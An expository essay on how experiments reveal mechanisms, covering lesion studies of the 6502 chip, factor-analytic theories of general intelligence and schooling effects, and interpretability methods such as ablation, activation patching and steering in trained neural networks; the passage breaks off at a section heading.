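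If many neighbouring neurons do similar work, an average over them or a tuning curve for one of them may be more informative than it is for transistors. But this redundancy also makes single lesions harder to interpret, because other parts can take over from the damaged one. In other ways the chip should have been easier to study than a brain, since it is smaller, has no random noise and allows perfect recording. The study shows that these methods can produce results like those from brain studies without explaining the system, though it doesn't prove that they fail on brains.

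A more damaging criticism is that the experiments covered a narrow range of behaviour. The chip just started up three games, with nobody playing, which used only some of its capabilities. Each game also mixed thousands of operations together. Jonas and Kording agree that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one addition. They could have written a program to do this, but chose not to because biologists can't make a brain do only one thing. Their results are therefore a fair warning about experiments without such control over behaviour, but much weaker evidence about what well-designed experiments on the chip could reveal.

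Neuroscientists might also object that they usually start with a hypothesis about what a part does, rather than applying methods blindly. Jonas and Kording partly agree, and say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests describing what each module does, then using the wiring diagram to work out how the modules fit together. It adds that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether the brain has a hierarchy like the chip's. A good hypothesis can make an experiment much more informative, but for the chip it would have come from computer engineering rather than from the recordings.

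*From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies on different grounds, arguing that their main contribution has been to separate mental functions from one another, wherever they are located in the brain. If one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another shows the reverse, the two abilities probably depend on different components. The chip is a problem for this reasoning too, because disabling one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and disabling another stops only *Space Invaders*, although both games run on the same general-purpose circuits. The inference is safer when each task isolates one operation, as carefully designed psychological tests try to do.

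### Removing several parts, and checking explanations

Jonas and Kording hoped that others would test new methods on systems whose workings are known. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using trained networks instead, but acknowledges that nobody knows how they work at an abstract level. Such networks may be more like brains than a chip is, but researchers would have no known answer to check a method's results against.

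In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) followed up the lesion experiment with a network small enough to examine closely. The network, produced by a program that imitates evolution, had 19 artificial neurons and 51 connections and played *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. But silencing that neuron altogether, which cut the same connection and ten others, did almost no harm.

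The neuron represented "no action", and its connection to itself kept its activity low. Without that connection, another input activated it so strongly that the player mostly stood still. Cutting that input as well restored normal play, because the self-connection was no longer needed to counteract it.

Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also cut many combinations of parts and calculated how much each part contributed to the score on average. This measure, the Shapley value, ranked the "no action" neuron as the most important, while single lesions had put it near zero. Testing combinations takes far more work, since the 6502 has over 6 million pairs of transistors alone, not counting larger groups. Fakhar and Hilgetag also stress that the measure shows how much a part contributes but not what it computes. They recommend using single lesions mainly to test hypotheses rather than to map functions.

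Testing a hypothesis well requires a way to tell a correct explanation from one that merely fits the data. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid, using ten simulated systems with known explanations, including the 6502, and altered versions in which the explanation was wrong. The only reliable measures were those that intervened on the system, including the parts that the explanation treated as irrelevant.

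One of their simpler examples shows why. A system has an input x and two other quantities that depend on it separately, with m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2. A wrong explanation is that x affects y only through m, with y = 1.5m + 0.5. Substituting for m gives 1.5(2x + 1) + 0.5, which is 3x + 2, so the wrong explanation fits every observation. But if a researcher forces m to be 0, y should become 0.5 under the wrong explanation, while in the real system y doesn't change.

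Thirty interventions were usually enough to expose a wrong explanation, but rare errors take more tests to find. If an explanation fails in one case in a hundred, a researcher needs about 300 random tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail. The method of Méloux and colleagues also needs an explanation to check, so it could help to confirm that part of the 6502 is an adder, but only after somebody had thought of looking for one.

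## General intelligence in people: a quantity inferred from test scores

Unlike Jonas and Kording, who could check their results against the chip's design, psychologists have no known answer to check theirs against. They also can't disable parts of a healthy person to see what stops working. They do have test scores from very large numbers of people, and the idea of a measurable general intelligence began with a pattern in such scores.

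In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman ranked up to 33 boys at a preparatory school by their examination results in four subjects, by how small a difference in pitch they could hear, and by their musical ability. He calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, which is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Every correlation was positive, so boys who ranked high in classics, for example, also tended to be good at telling two notes apart. The correlations ranged from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French.

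Spearman concluded that all these activities draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He later favoured a single function and, according to Science News' *Essence of g*, thought of it as "mental energy".

His numbers were rough. Measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are, so he corrected for it. One of his formulas gave a true correlation between intelligence and sensory discrimination of 1.01 at a village school and 1.04 at the preparatory school, but no true correlation can exceed 1. The basic pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold, has nevertheless held up for more than a century, with many kinds of test and in many populations.

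### Factor analysis

Spearman's method grew into factor analysis, which accounts for the correlations among many measured quantities with a few unmeasured ones, called factors. Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, puzzles and arithmetic. The correlation is 0.72 between vocabulary and puzzles, 0.63 between vocabulary and arithmetic, and 0.56 between puzzles and arithmetic. The simplest model has one factor, g, and treats each person's score on test i as

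scoreᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

Scores and g are both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The number λᵢ is the test's loading, which measures how closely the test follows the factor, and eᵢ is everything that affects only that test. If the e terms are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

λ₁λ₂ = 0.72, λ₁λ₃ = 0.63, λ₂λ₃ = 0.56

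Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives λ₁² = 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81, so λ₁ is 0.9. Then λ₂ is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8, and λ₃ is 0.63/0.9 = 0.7. Squaring each loading gives the share of the variance (the squared standard deviation) in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. The shares are 81 per cent for vocabulary, 64 per cent for puzzles and 49 per cent for arithmetic.

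The perfect fit is not evidence for the model, because three equations with three unknowns nearly always have a solution. Most sets of three positive correlations would have fitted too. With four tests, the model can fail. If it holds, then however the tests are split into two pairs, multiplying the correlations within the pairs should give the same product, λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. Spearman's four school subjects give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is about as close as could be expected from so few boys. Larger sets of tests usually need extra factors for groups of similar tests, such as verbal or spatial ones, with g above them.

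A person's g score is a weighted average of their test results, compared with other people's. An IQ score is a similar average, scaled so that the population's mean is 100 and its standard deviation is 15. Both scores describe a person's standing relative to others rather than an amount of something, as weight does, so a person with an IQ of 130 isn't 30 per cent more intelligent than average. g also doesn't include everything that thinking requires. If everybody had exactly the same memory, memory would contribute nothing to g, however much people relied on it.

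The value of g depends on which tests are used to calculate it, though often only slightly. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* calculated g for 76,783 British volunteers from four short tests, and it accounted for 38.9 per cent of the variance in their scores. Versions of g calculated from somewhat different tests correlated with the original at 0.8 or more.

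### Four explanations of the same correlations

The obvious explanation is that the tests all depend on one underlying ability, which people have in different amounts. Psychologists have variously proposed that its source is mental speed, working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds), brain size or the efficiency of nerve cells. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues accept that such things matter, but note that researchers have not agreed on any of them as the single cause.

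The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that no such ability is necessary. The mind might have 1,000 small elements of equal importance, with strength in one unrelated to strength in another. The vocabulary test might use 810 of them, the puzzles 640 and the arithmetic test 490, each set chosen at random. Vocabulary and puzzles would then share about 1,000 × 0.81 × 0.64 = 518 elements. Their correlation would be the number they share divided by the square root of the product of their totals, or 518/√(810 × 640) = 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.63 and 0.56 for the other two pairs. Factor analysis of these scores would again give loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but they would depend only on how many elements each test uses.

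Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections that the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised to Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although they should use few elements. Some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest, which is surprising if each ability uses elements from all over the mind.

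Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory is a more selective version of Thomson's idea. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that in Thomson's model, tests draw on all elements equally. In the newer theory, most tests draw on the same few general processes, such as controlling attention, and each also uses specialized ones, such as spatial or verbal skills. *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* describes the general processes as a bottleneck, since someone who loses track of a puzzle's rules will fail it even with excellent spatial skills. On this account, g is a composite of several abilities, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* denies that it is a psychological attribute.

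In the mutualism model of van der Maas and colleagues, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. A child with a good memory finds it easier to learn strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of memory. They borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

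Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up above Kᵢ by an amount that depends on the others.

If M = 0.5 in both directions between vocabulary and reasoning, a child whose limits are both 10 ends up at 20 in each. Another child with the same reasoning limit but a vocabulary limit of 13 ends up at 24 in vocabulary and 22 in reasoning. Across many children, the two abilities would correlate at 0.8 even if the limits were equally variable and uncorrelated. With three abilities, suitable values of M would reproduce the correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 exactly.

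Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 16 abilities whose limits were unrelated. When the abilities did not interact, the correlations between them were close to zero. Setting every interaction strength, M, to 0.05 raised the correlations to about 0.5. A single factor then fitted the scores well, although the simulation contained no general ability.

### Why more scores of the same kind cannot decide

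All four mechanisms can produce a correlation of 0.72 between vocabulary and puzzle scores. Testing a million people instead of a thousand would measure that correlation more precisely, but it wouldn't show which mechanism is responsible, because all four predict the same number. Méloux and colleagues had the same problem with a wrong explanation that fitted every observation of a simple system and failed only when somebody intervened on the system.

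Some versions of the theories predict different correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that if the abilities help one another in a circle, no factor model produces the same correlations. A detailed enough pattern of scores can therefore rule out some versions of a theory, but each theory is flexible enough that its supporters can usually find another version that fits.

Interventions are more promising, because the theories predict different results when one ability improves. Suppose a school teaches extra vocabulary. If g is a single cause of all the scores, vocabulary should improve but reasoning should not, because a test score doesn't affect g. Under mutualism, reasoning should also improve, but later. Under Thomson's theory or process overlap theory, reasoning should improve only if the lessons strengthened something needed for both tests.

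Following children over time can also help. In the mutualism simulation, early scores barely predict later ones, because the abilities have not yet had time to affect each other. In 1949, Nancy Bayley also found that real children's test scores in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with their scores at 18. However, tests for toddlers use very different tasks from tests for adults, so a single lifelong ability could produce the same result if the early tests measured it badly.

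Other researchers have intervened on mental processes directly. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, a 2023 experiment, people solved difficult visual puzzles while part of their working memory was busy with something else. They did worse when the part that controls attention was occupied, but not when their storage for words or images was. This result fits process overlap theory well. But it shows only that people need to control their attention to solve the puzzles, not that people differ on many tests because they differ in such control, as the theory also claims.

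The evidence for that second claim is mixed. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) reanalysed scores on tasks meant to measure the control of attention and memory. It found a moderate link between reasoning and general processing speed, which is not one of the control processes that the theory emphasises.

### Differences between people and the mechanism inside one person

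Fast typists often make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice. But any one typist who speeds up will probably make more mistakes. The relationship between speed and accuracy across people is then the opposite of the one within each person, and researchers who only compared typists with one another would not discover this, however much data they collected.

Factor analysis of test scores has the same limitation, since it uses only differences between people. In the mutualism simulation, one person may score highly because of exceptional memory and another because of exceptional language, with no shared cause behind the two high averages. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas and colleagues trace the problem to an old division in psychology between studying how the mind works in general and studying how people differ. They argue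 that joining the two requires models of the mechanism.

*Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether differences between children show how individual children develop. In one of its four studies, children aged 5 to 7 did 30 sessions of attention training. Children who did well on one trained task tended to do well on the others, but a single child's session-to-session changes in score were much less closely linked across tasks. In another study, children took a set of tests three times, a year apart. The correlations among the tests stayed very stable, but the children who improved on many tests in the first year were not the same ones who did so in the second.

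Demetriou and colleagues also report that g was very weakly related to their measure of developmental change. That result deserves more caution because the measure comes from their own theory of development, and because in two of the studies they tested children only twice and used a model to generate the rest of a ten-step sequence. Findings from real repeated tests are better evidence that g may describe a population well without describing how any one child's mind develops.

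### Whether schooling raises test scores

Schooling is the closest thing to a large intervention on intelligence. People who stay in education longer have higher scores, but children with higher scores also tend to stay longer, so the correlation alone does not show that schooling raises scores. Researchers cannot test this by randomly keeping half of a country's children out of school.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets with 615,812 people, using three designs that limit this problem.

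| Design | What researchers compare | People | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier score | People with different amounts of education, allowing for a test they took when young | 51,645 | 1.20 |
| School reform | People affected and unaffected by a change in compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 2.06 |
| Entry date | Children of nearly the same age who are in different school years because of a birthday cutoff | 107,204 | 5.23 |

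Norway's school reform illustrates the second design. Between 1955 and 1972, the country raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. Men took an intelligence test when they entered military service, so researchers could compare areas that had already changed with areas that had not. If, for example, a reform adds a quarter of a year to average schooling and half a point to average scores, the estimated effect is 0.5/0.25, or 2 points per year of schooling. The Norwegian estimate was 3.7 points per year. This method assumes that the reform affected scores only by keeping people in school longer.

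Each design has different weaknesses. Reforms affect only people who would otherwise have left school as early as possible, so the result may not apply to university students. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.9 to 3.2 points. The entry-date studies tested children at about 10 years old, while they were still at school, and many of the tests covered school subjects. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Parents can also weaken this design by sending an able child to school early or holding back a less able one.

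The earlier-score design has the most serious problem, which is measurement error. Suppose two teenagers both score 110, and only one goes on to university. Because the test is imperfect, that teenager's real ability was probably a little higher than the other's, and a later test will partly reflect this difference even if university has no effect. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) found that the estimated effect of higher education shrinks when the calculation allows for this error.

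Genetic studies provide another natural experiment, because parents pass on gene variants more or less at random. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used variants linked to longer education and estimated that each extra year of education raises intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points. It also found an effect of intelligence on education. These estimates can be wrong if the variants affect intelligence by some route other than education, which is hard to exclude when many of the same genes are linked to both.

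These studies are strong evidence that compulsory schooling raises test scores, since the same mistake is unlikely to explain all of their results. In the reform studies, the gains showed no sign of fading, even in people tested at around 70. The size of the gains is much less certain. *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* (2023) quotes published estimates from 1 to 10.8 points per year.

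Newer studies have mostly extended these findings. *Assigned vs. observed relative age* (2026) found that even the group of third-graders closest in age to the second-graders did better than them on every cognitive measure, but it still describes the effect of schooling on IQ as debated. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* (2025) used changes in the school-leaving age to study how well people find their way in a video game, and reports a causal link. Few schools teach navigation, so this result is harder to attribute to lessons that resemble the test.

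### General ability or particular skills

Higher scores could mean that school improves a general ability, or that it teaches several skills that the tests use. We could use the loadings to tell which. If school raised g by half a standard deviation in the earlier example, vocabulary should rise by 0.45 standard deviations, puzzles by 0.40 and arithmetic by 0.35. If vocabulary rose by 0.8 and the other two hardly changed, something other than g must have improved.

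In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) applied this reasoning to 1,091 Scots who took ten cognitive tests at about 70. Most had also taken an intelligence test at 11. The researchers fitted three models, each allowing for the score at 11. In the first, education affected the later scores only through g. In the second, it also affected some scores directly, and in the third it had only direct effects. The third model fitted best, with education linked directly to seven of the ten tests. The strongest link was with remembering a story. Education had no link with the other three tests, which measured short-term memory for digits, letters or positions. Earlier work on the same people had also found no link between education and reaction time.

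Spearman would probably have welcomed this result, because he thought education mainly affected specific abilities. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that schooling raises scores at all, because nobody assigned these people to different amounts of schooling and the conclusion depends on which of three models best fits one set of correlations. An improvement in seven of ten varied tests is fairly general in the everyday sense, even if it does not follow the loadings on g.

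Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's larger analysis found gains on tests of reasoning and memory as well as on tests of knowledge. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) suggests that school could produce these gains by improving strategies and test-taking skills, or by changing the brain through years of demanding mental work. According to Medical Xpress (2018), Ritchie and Tucker-Drob left open whether an extra year of school does more than make students better at taking tests. A reform study that gave many varied tests to everybody affected, and checked whether the gains followed the loadings, would be a better test than either analysis.

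### Twins, genes and brain damage

Heritability is the share of the differences between people's scores that goes with genetic differences. Psychologists estimate it by comparing identical twins with non-identical twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.8 and non-identical twins' at 0.5, a simple estimate of heritability is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 60 per cent. Twin studies of adult intelligence commonly estimate it at half or more. The calculation assumes that identical twins do not grow up in more similar environments than non-identical twins, except as a result of their genes.

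Test scores can be highly heritable and still rise with schooling, because heritability describes differences in a particular population under its existing conditions. For example, *The genetic lottery goes to school* (2025) reports that in Norway, after a single year of schooling, a genetic score for educational success predicted reading results about 6 per cent less strongly for each standard deviation increase in school quality.

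Researchers also apply factor analysis to genetic data to see whether the same variants are linked to many abilities. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) used a genetic g factor based on seven cognitive measures. Of 20 other traits, 15 were associated with this factor. Five, including educational attainment and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, had links with particular cognitive measures that the factor did not fully account for.

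A genetic g factor shows that the correlations between test scores are not just a product of shared lessons or familiarity with tests, but it does not show that the genes act through one ability. In the mutualism model, a gene that raised only the limit for memory would gradually affect everything that memory helps, so a geneticist would find it linked to many tests. Under process overlap theory, genes that affect attention would also be linked to many tests.

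Brain damage changes the system more directly. In 2010 Jan Gläscher and colleagues compared the locations of damage in 241 patients with their test scores. Low g was associated with damage to a network in the frontal and parietal parts of the brain, including the fibres that connect them, rather than with damage at a single spot or anywhere in the brain. Such a network could support a single ability or the general processes in process overlap theory. Damage to it might also lower many scores at once by cutting the connections between separate abilities. Strokes and injuries also don't occur at random, and doctors rarely have a patient's scores from before the damage.

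As Jensen and Eysenck argued, patients who lose one ability and keep the others are a problem for Thomson's version. They are not a problem for some other alternatives to a single g. If growth in one ability promotes growth in others mainly during development, damage to one ability in an adult need not affect the rest, but the same damage in childhood should hold them back more. This is difficult to test because young brains can also reorganise after an injury, which would hide the effect.

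### Whether g is a cause or a summary

Nearly everyone accepts that the correlations in the positive manifold are real and that one factor, g, summarises much of them. Researchers disagree about whether that factor corresponds to something in people that causes their scores. Recent papers can make this question sound settled. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) calls the existence of g "largely undisputed", and *Beyond Simple Averaging* (2026) describes a "broad consensus" that general cognitive ability exists. Those claims are fair if they refer to the correlations and the factor that summarises them.

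It is reasonable to take seriously the idea that g reflects a single cause. Supporters can argue that a common cause is the natural explanation when very different tests all correlate. Without one, they can say, it would be odd for versions of g from different tests to agree so closely and for a similar factor to appear in genetic data. The other theories also need many elements or interactions to explain what one quantity explains. But Thomson's theory of many elements and the mutualism model also lead us to expect agreement between different sets of tests, so that agreement cannot favour one cause over many.

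Those who regard g as a summary point to the simulations, which produce a strong general factor without including a general ability. They add that a century of searching has not found a single biological quantity that matches g. Similarly, an economist can calculate a price index from thousands of prices and use it to make predictions without supposing that the index sets the price of bread. But a real cause might have several parts, such as speed and attention, and then the failure to find one simple quantity would be little evidence against it.

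The summary view currently has slightly better support. It requires no undiscovered quantity, and it fits the Scottish schooling results and the weak links within individual children. But these findings count mainly against the idea that one quantity both explains the differences between people and governs how each person develops, so adult differences could still have a single cause. Psychologists can summarise much of the variation in scores with one number, but they have not shown that the mechanism behind the scores is simple. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* (2026) notes that research on abilities and school achievement still relies largely on correlational methods, so much of the new data has the same limitation as Spearman's.

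## The inside of trained neural networks: experiments on every part

Neural networks are the programs behind most current AI systems. A network turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to them. The weights start at random values, and a training program adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. In a language model, which writes text, the input represents the text so far, and the output is a list of scores, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next.

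Researchers can control a trained neural network more precisely than almost anything else in science. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and every activation (a number the network calculates on the way to its output). They can change any of these numbers, see what happens and put the original back. The same input and weights give the same output each time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware, so researchers can compare two runs after changing only one number between them.

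Unlike the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, a trained network has no engineers' design to check findings against, because training sets the weights without recording what each is for. Researchers therefore have to test an explanation by using it to predict the results of further interventions.

### Removing, copying, steering and retraining

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a component. A researcher runs an input through the network, runs it again with one component's activations held at zero, and compares the outputs. Later layers may rarely receive a zero in normal use, so some of the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the missing information. Many researchers therefore use the component's average activation over many inputs instead. Like the lesions in the chip study, ablation does not show what a component computes.

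Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, is more informative. Suppose a language model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of China is" with "Beijing". A researcher runs the sentence about China and saves the activations at one layer. She then runs the sentence about France, replaces the activations at that layer with the saved ones, and lets the remaining layers run. If the answer changes to "Beijing", the copied activations carried information about the country or its capital. She can repeat this for each layer and each word to find where that information is at every stage.

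Steering adds to a network's activations without removing what is already there. The activations at one layer and one word form a list of numbers h, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction for a subject such as lightning, a researcher can average the activations for texts about lightning and subtract the average for other texts, which gives a list v of the same length as h. While the network runs, she replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A positive α tends to bring lightning into the output and a negative α tends to keep it out, but a very large α usually produces nonsense.

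Researchers can investigate why training produced a particular network by retraining on altered data. Ablation, patching and steering can't show this because they all change a finished network. To make the comparison, researchers start two networks from the same random weights and give them the same examples in the same order, but change one kind of example for one network. Any difference between the trained networks then comes from the changed examples. The result might depend on the starting weights, so researchers need to repeat the comparison with several different random starts. These repeats mean that retraining takes by far the most computation of these interventions.

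### A network that learned to add on a clock

The best-known full explanation of a trained network is of a very small one, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). This is like adding hours on a clock face numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 passes the top and gives 150 − 113 = 37.

There are 113², or 12,769, pairs of numbers to add. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them and kept the rest for testing. The network soon memorised the answers to every training pair but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

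Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the network was adding angles. It uses several frequencies k, each of which places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. For each frequency, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The network converts the two numbers, a and b, into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. It combines them using standard identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). This adds the angles, and since a full turn brings an angle back to where it began, the network never has to subtract 113.
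3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct and is smaller otherwise.
4. It adds these values over all the frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency would leave the right answer barely ahead of some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, just short of a full turn. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the same wrong answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

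The waves in the weights might still have been a by-product, like the rhythms Jonas and Kording found in the chip, so Nanda and colleagues tested this by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's error, and removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main processing stage with values from their formulas. The error rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change.

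These tests are convincing because the researchers interfered with both the parts that were important according to their explanation and the parts that were irrelevant. Méloux and colleagues found that the only reliable measures of an explanation involved interfering with both kinds of parts. The explanation also covers what the parts compute.

However, explaining one network trained on one simple task took a great deal of manual work, and not every network that learns this task works the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings led to different mechanisms, and looks for a more abstract algorithm that these mechanisms share.

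### A network that predicted orbits

Kepler's ellipses predicted where Mars would be, but Newton's law explained the ellipses and also applied to the Moon and to falling stones. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

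Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it a little further on the new task of giving the force on each planet. They reasoned that any learner must fill in what a few examples leave open, and that how it does so reveals its assumptions. A network that already represented masses and distances in a Newtonian way should need only a few examples to get the forces right.

After seeing 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Three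 left out distance, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in every sample, so the task was not too hard. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb rather than one law. They found something similar in networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. These networks often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. They had apparently learned as much about the board as their training task required.

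*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the orbit network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random list of numbers, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its map of space was too distorted to calculate distances reliably.

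Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, adding a little random noise to make them less sensitive to small errors. They then looked for forces and ellipses using linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to recover some quantity. When a network could use the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When it could use only the last two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They called the network with the longer memory Keplerian and the other Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions.

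The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. If Δt is a short time step and a is the planet's acceleration, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

A network given only two positions therefore needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law requires no more. As they acknowledge, a probe also finds only what researchers have thought to look for. And it can recover information that the network contains but never uses. To show that a network uses the force, researchers would have to alter the force encoded in its activations and check that the predicted orbit changes to match.

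Both studies conclude that accurate predictions don't reveal how a network makes them. Psychologists have the same difficulty with test scores, which several theories of intelligence predict equally well. Unlike psychologists, Liu and colleagues could change one feature of the learner, retrain it, and see the mechanism change.

### Tracing steps in large language models

Large language models have billions of weights, and a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. To get round this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very long list. They hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as Texas.

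In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which used a related technique to trace how features in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku affected one another. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and helped produce the answer "Austin". The researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they had found only a small part of what the model was doing. The published examples are good evidence that such intermediate steps exist, but they are a weak guide to how models usually work.

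Newer work at Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), studies intermediate steps differently. It calculates a direction in the activations for every token in the model's vocabulary. On average over a thousand texts, moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, immediately or later. The researchers can use these directions to list the words that a set of activations most promotes, or to replace one concept with another.

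One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared on the list in the middle layers. The researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else alone. The answer changed from 8 to 6.

Exchanging the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than exchanging the answers directly, which suggests that the model worked out the animal before the number of legs. If the spider direction had only contained a trace of the number 8, both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

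Gurnee and colleagues tried such exchanges on 50 two-step questions. The answer changed as intended in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another test, they used the same exchange, such as France for China, in several questions, such as those about a country's capital or language. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 attempts succeeded, and 101 succeeded when they doubled the strength of the exchange. The exchanges succeeded most often for countries and least often for numbers.

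Some tasks did not depend on these directions. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it evidently also represented the language in some other form. Removing the ten strongest directions at each position across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice tests of knowledge.

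These experiments are more informative than removing transistors from the chip. There are countless ways to break a system, but deliberately changing an answer from 8 to 6 requires a fairly accurate idea of what the activations represent. The method still has large gaps. It can name only concepts that have a single token of their own, and it lists words without showing how they are related. At some points in the model, the researchers cannot make sense of the list. The directions also account for at most about 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, so most of what the model calculates lies outside them.

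### The dispute over explaining networks by their parts

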